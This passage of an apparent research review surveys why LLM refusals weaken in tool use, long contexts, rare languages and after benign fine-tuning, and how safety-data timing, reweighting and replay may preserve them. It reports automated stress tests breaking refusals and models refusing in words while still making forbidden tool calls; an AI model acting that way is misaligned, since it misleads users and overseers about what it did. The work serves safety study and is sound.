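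The models still recognized harm in the tool setting, where a linear probe trained in chat could separate harmful from harmless requests with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance). But with tools, the models refused only when this internal signal was much stronger than it had to be in chat. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and refusal in models weakened by harmless fine-tuning, but here the gap appeared without any further training. A model that recognizes a harmful request but answers it has therefore not necessarily lost a refusal, because it may never have connected recognition to refusal in that setting.

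Rodríguez and colleagues also found that refusals were easier to break in the tool setting than in chat. They took requests that a model refused in both settings and ran the same automated stress test in each. The test broke no chat refusals in either the 70-billion-parameter Llama or the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but with tools it broke all of Llama's refusals and 20 percent of Gemma's. Refusals that barely hold in tool use may therefore be among the first lost in later training, although the researchers did not fine-tune the models further to test this.

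Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When tools were available, 10 to 52 percent of these requests led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. In four of the five models, the internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call rather than a safer one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weaker signal explains only part of the failure.

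A few sentences of instruction can recover much of the missing caution. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models on requests for protected data in fields such as medicine and law. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31 percent of cases. A prompt telling it to check that each action was authorized raised this to 73 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80 to 95 percent. The prompt did not change any weights, so the models must already have been able to behave more safely, but the setting did not reliably trigger that behavior.

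Some of this caution was reluctance to use tools. Claude made no tool call in 74 percent of the neutral cases. When the six models did call a tool, they avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time, although in most fields the benchmark counted any access to data as forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which a model given the safety prompt refused in words but still made the forbidden call.

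Other tests also found that models behaved less safely with tools, but the size of the change varied. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models rules for financial transactions. Both followed the rules perfectly in text but broke them in up to 85 percent of cases when they had tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text and found that the average rate of failed refusals rose by only 5.7 percentage points with tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6 to 18.1 percent.

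A model can refuse less often without causing more harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna alone and inside a program for drug research. Inside the program, its refusal rate fell from 46 to 8.7 percent, and its rate of successful harmful answers also fell, from 2.7 to 1.3 percent.

Scarce safety data are a plausible cause of the gap between chat and tool use, but nobody outside Anthropic has shown this. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments cannot determine which stage of training produced the gap. Training in tool use could also have contributed. If nearly all of a model's training examples with visible tools reward calling them, they weaken refusal in that setting, much like the harmless long tasks in the two-weight model. The model could then lose a refusal that had carried over from chat, or never develop one. Testing the same requests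 before and after training in tool use would distinguish these possibilities.

### Refusal in very long contexts

An assistant that has to refuse a request at step forty of a task must also handle all the text it has already read. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles. They used the easiest tasks in a standard collection, with detailed instructions, so that the agents could complete them when there was no filler.

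Refusal rates changed in different directions when 200,000 random tokens followed the task. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80 percent and fell to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but to about half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

A general loss of ability probably explains much of this. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80 to 40 percent. A model that can no longer follow its task may stop refusing because it has lost track of the harmful request. It may also appear to refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, which Hadeliya and colleagues suspect happened in some cases. They suggest that the models trained mostly on short sequences. If so, long contexts were rare in training for every kind of behavior, not just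 safety behavior.

Filler also differs from a real long task. In these tests, the harmful request was the main task, whereas the assistant at step forty finds a harmful instruction in a file after many harmless steps. The results show that refusal can depend on length alone, but they do not measure how well a model refuses partway through its own work.

### Missing refusals and poor comprehension in less common languages

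A language can be rare in pretraining, in safety data or in both. Too little pretraining text limits how well a model understands the language. If the language is rare only in the safety data, the model might understand harmful requests but be unlikely to refuse them.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They estimated each language's frequency in the training data from its share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, because companies rarely publish their data mixtures. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with a share above 1 percent, and 78.9 percent in those between 0.1 and 1 percent. In six languages below 0.1 percent, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba, they refused only 43.9 percent. They refused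 about 10 percent of harmless requests in these six languages, so they were not refusing at random.

Inside the models, a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in common languages also separated them in rare ones, usually with a score above 0.85 on the same scale as before. But harmful requests in rare languages scored lower along this direction. Artificially strengthening the signal restored many refusals, though rarer languages needed a larger boost. Similarly, in the tool setting, the models detected harm but needed a stronger signal to refuse.

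A few examples helped once the model's recognition of harm had carried over to a rare language. Aziz and colleagues built a separate classifier from the model's activations in common languages and used examples from a rare language only to adjust its threshold. One or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved the classifier. They did not train the model itself, but their result suggests that a few examples can help a lot when they only need to adjust how a model uses something it already represents.

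In still rarer languages, models seem to have trouble even recognizing harmful requests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model failed to refuse 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were much less distinct in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik than in English. Strengthening the English refusal signal almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but left it above 40 percent in Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian. Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, which may make it harder for the model to apply what it learned from Persian text.

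These figures probably overstate the danger, because Ivanova counted every non-refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, where the model failed to refuse about a quarter of the requests, only 16 percent of its answers counted as successful attacks. The difference could be larger in languages in which the model is less proficient.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension separately by asking models to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2 percent of the goals when the requests were in English, but only 10 to 48 percent in four less common languages. They gave harmful answers less often in those languages (52.7 percent, compared with 64.3 percent in English), but they were not safer, because their answers failed more often and they did not refuse more.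 Larger models identified 60 to 95 percent of the goals, so poor comprehension should matter less for them.

*TukaBench* (2026), a safety test in African languages, counts refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers separately. The combined rate of harmful and off-target answers was higher in languages with less data, though neither rate alone showed a clear link to the amount of data. Off-target answers were also more common in the African languages than in English when the requests were harmless, which points to a problem of comprehension rather than safety.

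The model may have barely learned a language such as Tajik, and may never have learned to refuse in it. In Swahili or Burmese, the models often understood enough to recognize harm, so missing refusals are a better explanation there than poor comprehension. None of these studies shows whether the safety data contained a few examples in those languages or none, and none tested whether the models had once refused more reliably.

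### Does later training weaken refusals more in less common languages?

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how often the model refused 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili, which the fine-tuning data did not include. The last column below shows the fall in the refusal rate as a share of the original rate.

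| Language | Refusals before | Change | Net fraction of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1% | −5.3 points | 7% |
| Chinese | 66.3% | −8.1 points | 12% |
| Korean | 59.8% | −10.3 points | 17% |
| Swahili | 50.9% | −9.3 points | 18% |

The model lost a larger fraction of its refusals in languages where it initially refused less often. The two-weight model predicts this if the weaker refusals had smaller margins. But the result does not isolate the effect of rarity, because the model's initial reliability differed across the four languages, and the uncertainty ranges for English and Swahili overlap. In six other languages that were not in the fine-tuning data, the refusal rate fell by an average of 4.9 points, slightly less than in English, and it appeared to rise in Arabic and Bengali.

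The increase in harmful answers was also not larger for rarer languages. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2 percent of the Korean answers before fine-tuning and 17.9 percent after, while the rates in English and Swahili hardly changed. The model refused much less often in Swahili without a matching rise in flagged answers, perhaps because its answers were poor or the classifier was less accurate in Swahili. The Korean rate rose about as much when the fine-tuning data contained no Korean.

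The classifier probably overestimated the damage, since it also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests. On one training run, it measured a rise of 14.1 points, while three outside readers who did not know which model had written each answer found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. Nikkumbh and colleagues thus confirmed a loss in Korean, but only roughly 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier had measured.

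In a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages, and tested each model in English and in its fine-tuning language. Again, safety did not consistently decline more in rarer languages. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, a four-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma model, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language except Irish, probably one of the rarest in its pretraining data. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning in most languages, but it also answered fewer harmless ones, so some of its apparent safety gain may have been a loss of ability.

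## Putting safety examples in earlier: does it make them last?

Developers usually keep safety examples for the end of training. They have little control over how customers fine-tune a model after its release, but they can choose when to introduce safety examples in their own training. Mixing some of these examples into pretraining, a practice called early exposure, might make the safe behavior harder to remove through later fine-tuning.

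Putting safety examples in earlier might not make them last. The invented facts that Chang, Park and colleagues inserted into pretraining began to fade right after the last exposure, so examples from early in training would have the most time to fade.

### Mixing later data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested early exposure in small language models. They pretrained each model on general web text, post-trained it on a specialized dataset as a developer would, and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data as a customer might. The specialized dataset contained either music-related text or instructions with answers, and the fine-tuning data covered chemistry, music or instructions. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. Each specialized dataset had up to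 300 million tokens.

In some runs, the researchers also mixed between a quarter and all of the specialized dataset into pretraining. They measured the loss on unseen specialized text right after post-training (the immediate loss) and again after fine-tuning (the retained loss).

Seeing the music data during pretraining hardly changed a model's loss on that data right after post-training, because post-training continued until the model stopped improving. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, models that had trained on more of the music data during pretraining had lower loss on it. Models that perform equally well at release can therefore differ in how much they later forget, and a developer that tests refusals only before release would miss the difference.

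A model that learns little during fine-tuning will probably also forget little, so a fair comparison has to account for how well each model learned the new task. Feng and colleagues varied the learning rates and other settings widely and compared the best trade-offs they found between learning and forgetting. At equal loss on the fine-tuning data, early exposure gave a lower retained loss in all four combinations of datasets.

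### Is it the timing or the extra exposures?

In those comparisons, the models that saw the specialized data early also got more training on it, up to one extra pass. To separate timing from the amount of exposure, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass in total through the music data. For example, a model that trained on a quarter of that data during pretraining got the other three quarters in post-training.

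With datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, immediate loss got worse and retained loss kept improving as the early portion grew. Timing therefore seems to matter even when the number of exposures is fixed. The researchers conclude that the best allocation lies between the two extremes, but the reason to hold some data back seems to be mainly immediate performance, since retained loss was better with more data early.

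No experiment controlled both the exposure count and how well the models learned the new task. This comparison used a single learning rate for fine-tuning and did not match the models on how well they learned chemistry. The comparisons that did match them on the new task did not fix the exposure count.

Results from models with one billion parameters were mostly similar. Early exposure helped them retain the music data and a modern instruction dataset that includes safety examples alongside chat, mathematics and code. It made no noticeable difference to how well they retained an older instruction dataset at equal fine-tuning loss. However, the researchers measured loss on whole datasets, not how often the models refused.

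They also looked for the same effect in OLMo-2, a public model with seven billion parameters. They could not change its pretraining, so they used the pretrained model's loss on each of 50,000 post-training examples to measure how familiar the example was. They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on chemistry. It forgot the unfamiliar examples more. Among examples that the post-trained model had predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

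This is close to a direct test of whether behaviors backed by rare examples are lost early, because the model had learned both groups equally well before the fine-tuning began. But familiarity depends on more than how often the model has seen an example. A pretrained model can also predict an example well because its wording is simple, and simple wording may itself be harder to forget.

### Why early examples might last

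Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues solved. Some patterns in their model are the same in all the data. Others are shared, but the datasets require different values for them. The rest appear only in the specialized data.

In the equation from Saxe and colleagues, a pattern that starts at exactly zero never grows. Without early exposure, the specialized patterns are still at zero when post-training begins, so post-training can improve the model only by changing the shared patterns. Later fine-tuning changes those patterns again, and the model forgets what it learned in post-training.

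With early exposure, pretraining starts to build the specialized patterns. Post-training can then strengthen them, and later fine-tuning leaves them alone if its data do not use them. The strength of a specialized pattern during pretraining is roughly

effective strength = share of the specialized data × strength within that data

A small share can therefore be enough if the pattern is strong, but below some threshold pretraining does not learn it.

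The theory assumes that later data never use the specialized patterns. This is plausible for music and chemistry, but harmless long tasks would contradict the refusal at step forty, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the refusal would survive training on those tasks. Some ability to refuse also exists before post-training. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a pretrained model could already continue a refusal once it had started one.

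### Slope, curvature and concentrated data

Early exposure may also help because it dilutes the safety examples with other data. In safety fine-tuning, they usually make up much of the data. The effect of this concentration depends on the shape of the loss around the point where training stops.

Let L be the loss on examples of the behavior that developers want to keep, and let Δ be the change in the weights during later training. For small changes,

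change in L ≈ g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ

The first-order term, g · Δ, is the effect of the slope. The gradient g points in the direction that L rises fastest, so this term is positive when later training moves the weights uphill on the old loss. It is zero if the old loss is at a minimum or if Δ is orthogonal to g. The second-order term, ½ Δᵀ H Δ, is the effect of curvature. It grows with the square of the distance moved and can raise the loss even where the slope is zero. Ung and colleagues used curvature to explain why their model forgot safety tasks more.

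In the two-weight model, when the half-learned weight falls by 0.1, the slope accounts for 0.037 of the rise in loss and curvature for only 0.005. The same fall in the fully learned weight raises the loss by only 0.005, all from curvature. A half-learned rare behavior is therefore vulnerable mainly because of the slope, whereas curvature is the main cause once a behavior is well learned.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) measured both terms in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on narrow data mixed with different amounts of pretraining data, then trained it on pretraining data again and tracked its loss on the narrow data. As the share of narrow data in the mix increased, curvature contributed more to the change in loss, and curvature along the direction of the new updates rose steadily. The model could therefore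 lose the fine-tuned behavior even when the gradients of the old and new data did not conflict.

A high share helps a model learn a behavior quickly, but these results suggest it can also make the behavior easier to undo. If so, a developer might get more durable refusals by mixing the same safety examples with ordinary text. The experiment used a very small model and did not test refusals.

In larger models, the evidence on curvature is about how models forget their pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used a training method that favors flat regions of the loss. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1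 with this method and 0.5 without it, at equal loss on the code. The researchers also applied the method to a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, but only for an extra 50 billion tokens near the end of its training, because it roughly doubles the computation in each step. The model then forgot 31 percent less when they fine-tuned it on mathematics.

A flat average loss may do little to protect a rare refusal, as in the two-weight model. Watts and colleagues did not measure individual behaviors.

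Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, studied dilution in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They computed the update that a mixture of mathematics and general text would produce, then found how large a step in that direction the model could take before its loss on general text rose. Beyond that size, curvature raises the loss more than the slope lowers it. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the model could take only very small steps, and adding general text allowed larger ones. The measurements suggested using about 70 percent general text, while in actual training about 60 percent gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge. This supports dilution as a way to protect what the model already knows, but the researchers did not test whether the newly learned mathematics would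 last longer.

### Starting safety data at different points in pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety data. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added the safety data at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated as safe. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful text.

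Every model then received the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass through a set of math word problems. After each stage, the researchers tested the models on harmful requests, generating answers with both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the harm tag.

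| Stage tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After the mathematical word problems | About 20% | 0% |

The differences between starting points were clearest after the word problems, which resembles the hidden benefit that Feng and colleagues found. But the table compares how safe the models were, not how much safety they lost. With ordinary sampling, the model with the 20 percent start was already one of the safest before the word problems, so its advantage afterwards does not show that its refusals faded more slowly.

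The earliest start probably works best with SafeBeam because SafeBeam depends on the harm tag, and a model that starts earlier gets more practice predicting it. Ordinary sampling does not use the tag in this way. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may form more durable safe behavior if it first learns from general safe text, but chance could also explain the small advantage of a 20 percent start over a 0 percent start. They sampled answers five times from each model, which does not show how much the results would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

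Starting earlier also meant more safety data, as the researchers acknowledge. If safety data made up a constant share of the training data once introduced, a model that started getting them 20 percent of the way through training would get 80 percent as many safety examples as one that got them from the beginning, and a model that started at 60 percent would get 40 percent as many. The number of examples could therefore explain why the 20 percent model was safer than the 60 percent model after the word problems, but not why it was safer than the model that started at the beginning, which had more safety examples.

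The word problems were also a mild test, since such data rarely weakened refusals in the experiments by Cao, Lyu and colleagues. The best starting point was also not the same for every kind of attack. When the researchers added automatically optimized text designed to break refusals, the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling, but with SafeBeam, starting at 20 or 60 percent was clearly safer than starting at the beginning.

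### Learning tasks at separate times

A delay may help by giving the model time to learn one task before a conflicting one. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested this in tiny two-layer transformers. Each prompt contained four strings of five symbols, each followed by its first or last symbol, and then a new string. The model had to work out from the examples which of the two to copy from the new string.

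In balanced training, each task made up half of the data throughout. In imbalanced training, one task started at 90 percent of the data and fell gradually to 50 percent. All 100 models with imbalanced training learned to handle new strings on both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced training did.

The researchers then trained the successful models to refuse one of the tasks, while the other task made up 10 percent of the data. Models from balanced training also began to refuse the task they were supposed to keep doing, especially early in this stage, but models from imbalanced training rarely did.

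The difference came from how the models had organized the tasks internally. When the researchers replaced the second attention layer's output with its average, the models from balanced training became much worse at both tasks, with accuracies of 52 and 43 percent. The models from imbalanced training fell to 2 percent accuracy at copying the first symbol but stayed at 99 percent at copying the last. Because these models had learned the tasks mostly at separate times, they had partly separate circuits for them, and training could change one circuit with little effect on the other.

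This finding may be compatible with the one on early exposure, though the two seem to conflict because early exposure mixes data that developers would otherwise keep apart. In the smaller models of Feng and colleagues, the specialized data made up only about 3 percent of pretraining, far from a balanced mixture. And the imbalanced training still included some of the less common task from the beginning.

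A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues comes closer to testing whether early lessons last. They trained two groups of models on invented profiles, some of which broke rules such as "Bob is always a builder". The share of rule-breaking profiles stayed at 40 percent for one group and rose from 5 to 80 percent for the other, so both saw about the same number in total. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on profiles that followed the rules. Violations became almost equally rare in the two groups' freely generated text. But when a prompt specifically called for a rule, the models that had started with mostly rule-following data were less likely to break it.

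These results suggest that a model could keep a refusal more reliably if training first gave it a clear version of the rule. But the researchers did not train the models on contradictory data afterwards, so they did not test whether separate circuits make a refusal last. Separate circuits could also hurt a rare refusal, which may depend on what the model learned from common ones.

### Late data can work nearly as well

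In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared early and late placement of safety examples in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations and tested the models on questions with one acceptable and one harmful action. A model pretrained without the documents chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. When the documents made up about 1 percent of the training data throughout, the rate fell to 9 percent. On questions with no matching documents, it fell from 40 to 6 percent.

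The researchers then added the documents only at the very end of pretraining, during an extra billion tokens. After the same post-training, the rate was 13.2 percent with documents throughout pretraining and 15.2 percent with documents only at the end. The late version used about a tenth as many documents, so each one apparently had a larger effect. The early version's small advantage could come from its extra exposures or from chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

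Before post-training, late documents had changed the models' choices more than documents spread throughout pretraining. During post-training, the effect of the spread-out documents grew relative to that of the late ones. This resembles Feng and colleagues' finding that holding data back improved immediate performance but not retention, though here the number of exposures also differed.

Early examples of bad behavior did not have the same lasting effect. Spreading documents about badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining raised the model's rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 percent. After post-training, however, this model chose the harmful action less often than the model trained without the added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The effect of early placement therefore also depends on later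 training.

### Costs, and the problem of scale

The experiments on timing range from toy models to models of moderate size:

| Study | Largest model | Pretraining data | Reported computing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruijns and colleagues | Two layers in the main tests | 20,000 short sequences, repeated | About 20 minutes on one graphics card per model |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 20 billion tokens | One machine with eight L40S chips |
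| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion parameters | 600 billion tokens | 32 H100 chips for 6 to 7 days per model |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion tokens | About 20,000 H100 hours per model |

Late placement takes much less compute to test, because developers can start from an existing pretrained model. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the extra billion tokens in the experiment by Tice and colleagues took roughly 40 H100 hours. Trying a different early mixture would have taken the full 20,000 hours.

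The amount of pretraining data, as well as model size, makes it hard to apply these results to the largest models. Feng and colleagues added up to 300 million specialized tokens to about 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a share of about 3 percent. The same dataset would make up less than 0.01 percent of the 4 trillion tokens used to pretrain OLMo-2 7B. Under the researchers' theory, the strength of a specialized pattern falls in proportion to its share of the data, so a model might never learn it during pretraining.

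The problem is worse for a rare kind of refusal. Suppose a developer has 300 examples of refusals in long tasks and spreads them evenly over 4 trillion tokens, about 13 billion tokens apart. If each example's effect faded as memory of the invented facts did in Chang, Park and colleagues' larger model, the combined effect left at the end would be only about two thirds of the gain from a single exposure. If the developer instead placed the same examples 100 steps apart at the end of pretraining, about 27 times the gain from one exposure would remain.

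Refusals may not fade the way invented facts do, because common refusals can reinforce rare ones. The calculation also leaves out any lasting benefit from patterns that form early. Still, a few hundred examples spread through a large pretraining run would probably have little effect unless developers repeat them or generate many more.

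## Repeating, reweighting and replaying scarce safety examples

A developer who has only 300 refusals from long tasks can increase their effect on training by upsampling them, which means showing each one more often than it occurs in the data, or by reweighting them, which means multiplying their loss by a larger number. Both methods mainly speed up learning. To prevent the model from forgetting the behavior later, the developer can use replay, which mixes old safety examples into later training. Developers can combine any of these methods with placing safety data earlier in training, or with explanations of why a request deserves refusal.

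### Weighting by inverse frequency

The usual form of reweighting gives every kind of example the same total influence. In a dataset of N examples of K kinds, where kind k has n_k examples, the loss on each example of kind k gets the multiplier

multiplier = N / (K · n_k)

With 990 common refusals and 10 rare ones, the multipliers are 0.505 and 50, and each kind supplies half of the total.

In the two-weight model, each weight then closes 5 percent of its remaining gap at every step, and both reach 0.9 after about 45 steps. The multipliers make the model learn the rare refusal about 50 times faster and the common one half as fast.

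This calculation uses the whole dataset at every step, but real training uses small batches. If each batch holds a single example, the rare refusal comes up about once in 100 steps, and its multiplier turns a step size of 0.1 into one of 5. The first rare example moves the weight from 0 to 5, far past the target of 1, and the second moves it to −15. Upsampling avoids this overshoot. If the developer draws the rare refusal in half of the steps, the average movement is the same, but no step covers more than a tenth of the gap.

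### When the multipliers stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that such multipliers change a deep network's decisions early in training but have less and less effect as training continues. The two-weight model shows one reason. Once both outputs reach their targets, the loss is zero, and multiplying zero by 50 changes nothing. The multipliers therefore affect how soon the model reaches the targets but not its final outputs.

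Classifiers usually train on a logarithmic loss, which never quite reaches zero. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a large margin m, this loss is about exp(−m), and a multiplier c gives

c · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln c))

A multiplier of 50 therefore has the same effect on the loss as subtracting ln 50 (about 3.9) from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 1. But a network that can fit all its data keeps increasing its margins, and 3.9 hardly matters next to a margin of 100.

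Methods that keep margins from growing can preserve some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large model weights restored part of it, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that the multipliers also keep working if the loss shrinks polynomially instead of exponentially as the margin grows. With a loss of 1/m², for example, a multiplier of 50 is equivalent to dividing the margin by about 7, however large the margin becomes.

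Language models do not fit their pretraining text completely, so loss multipliers should keep their effect during pretraining. Several passes through a small safety dataset are closer to the case Byrd and Lipton studied, where the model fits its training data completely. In that case, reweighting would make rare refusals reliable sooner, but it would protect them from later training only if safety training would otherwise have ended before the model fully learned them.

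### Repetition raises the forgetting baseline

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how much of a text a language model retains after it stops training on that text. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of unfamiliar text, and then resumed ordinary training. They tracked the fraction of tokens in the batch that the model's top prediction got right. This fraction fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Its lowest point, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger models.

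In a model with 125 million parameters, inserting the batch more times raised the baseline, with differences of about one percentage point. Spacing out the insertions changed the baseline by only about a tenth of a point, however long the gaps were.

We would expect this from how invented facts fade during pretraining. Suppose a model sees a fact ten times and then trains for another 10,000 steps. With the decay measured by Chang, Park and colleagues, exposures 10 steps apart leave a total of 0.99 times the initial gain from one exposure, and exposures 100 steps apart leave 0.95. A single exposure leaves about 0.10. Long after the last exposure, the number of exposures matters far more than their spacing.

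The baseline measures more than memory, because the inserted text came from the same collection as the rest of the training data and the model could have predicted many of its tokens without training on it. Tirumala and colleagues also found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. A refusal's lead in probability over compliance could likewise keep shrinking while the model still refused.

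### Bringing back the examples that are fading

Spacing appears to matter much more in *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026), which uses a scheduling rule from flashcard software. The researchers trained already trained models further on newer Wikipedia text or code, with old text making up at most 20 percent of each batch. Each old example returns one step after its first successful review and six steps after its second. Each later gap is about 2.5 times the last, so the next three are 15, 38 and 95 steps. A review succeeds if the model still predicts the text well enough; otherwise, that example's schedule starts again.

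The table shows accuracy on questions about the old Wikipedia text.

| Further training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| With old text chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| With the hardest old text | 27.4% | – |
| With old text on a schedule | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Tirumala and colleagues kept the later data the same and reinserted a whole batch at fixed intervals, while Atreya and colleagues changed the later data and chose which examples to bring back. The advantage of Atreya and colleagues' method over random replay therefore probably comes from using a limited number of slots for examples the model is forgetting, rather than from the gaps between replays. Always choosing the hardest text improved retention much less, perhaps because it leaves out examples the model has only begun to forget.

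These results need replication. The questions were multiple-choice, and 11.7 percent is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so TinyLlama may have partly lost the ability to answer in the right format. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the share of old text from 20 to 35 percent cut TinyLlama's accuracy on old questions from 49.6 to 23.4 percent and also lowered its accuracy on new ones. Surprisingly, random replay lowered Llama's score on grade-school mathematics from 77.6 to 6.8 percent, while training on new text alone lowered it only to 38.8 percent. Each of these mathematics scores comes from a single training run.

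If the method holds up, it could suit rare refusals. It would often replay refusal examples that the model forgot quickly, even if the developer did not know they were rare. However, neither study varied how rare the examples were or tested refusals.

### Replaying refusals during fine-tuning

Replay can restore the half-learned refusal that the two-weight model lost during fine-tuning. If this refusal makes up 5 percent of the fine-tuning data, its weight falls from 0.63 to about 0.1 in the first 30 steps, climbs back after about 280 steps, and eventually reaches 1. With a share of 1 percent, the weight falls to about 0.01 before it recovers. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar early drop when they replayed old biographies.

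The choice of examples to replay matters as much as the amount of replay. If the replayed refusals keep their original proportions, with 99 common ones for each rare one, a replay share of 5 percent gives the rare refusal a share of only 0.05 percent, which is too little to keep its weight from falling below zero.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested replay and related methods on real refusals. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests that sound harmful, and then fine-tuned it on one of three ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests afterwards.

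| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Penalty on changing internal signals | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Removal of conflicting updates | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The last two methods use stored safety examples, equal in number to 5 percent of the new task's data. Replay with stored outputs, known as dark experience replay, also keeps the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. It adds a penalty for moving away from them:

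loss = loss on the new task + λ · (current scores − stored scores)²

The stored scores record how strongly the model preferred its answer, so the penalty protects the margin as well as the answer itself.

The method that removes conflicting updates compares the new task's gradient, g, with the gradient on the stored safety examples, s. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it replaces g with

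g − (g · s / |s|²) · s

In the two-weight model, this keeps the rare refusal at 0.63 while the model still learns the new task. Training changes only the weight on the part of the new input that the refusal does not share.

Both methods slightly reduce performance on the new task. The mathematics score was 24.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 22.0 percent with stored outputs and 22.6 percent with conflict removal.

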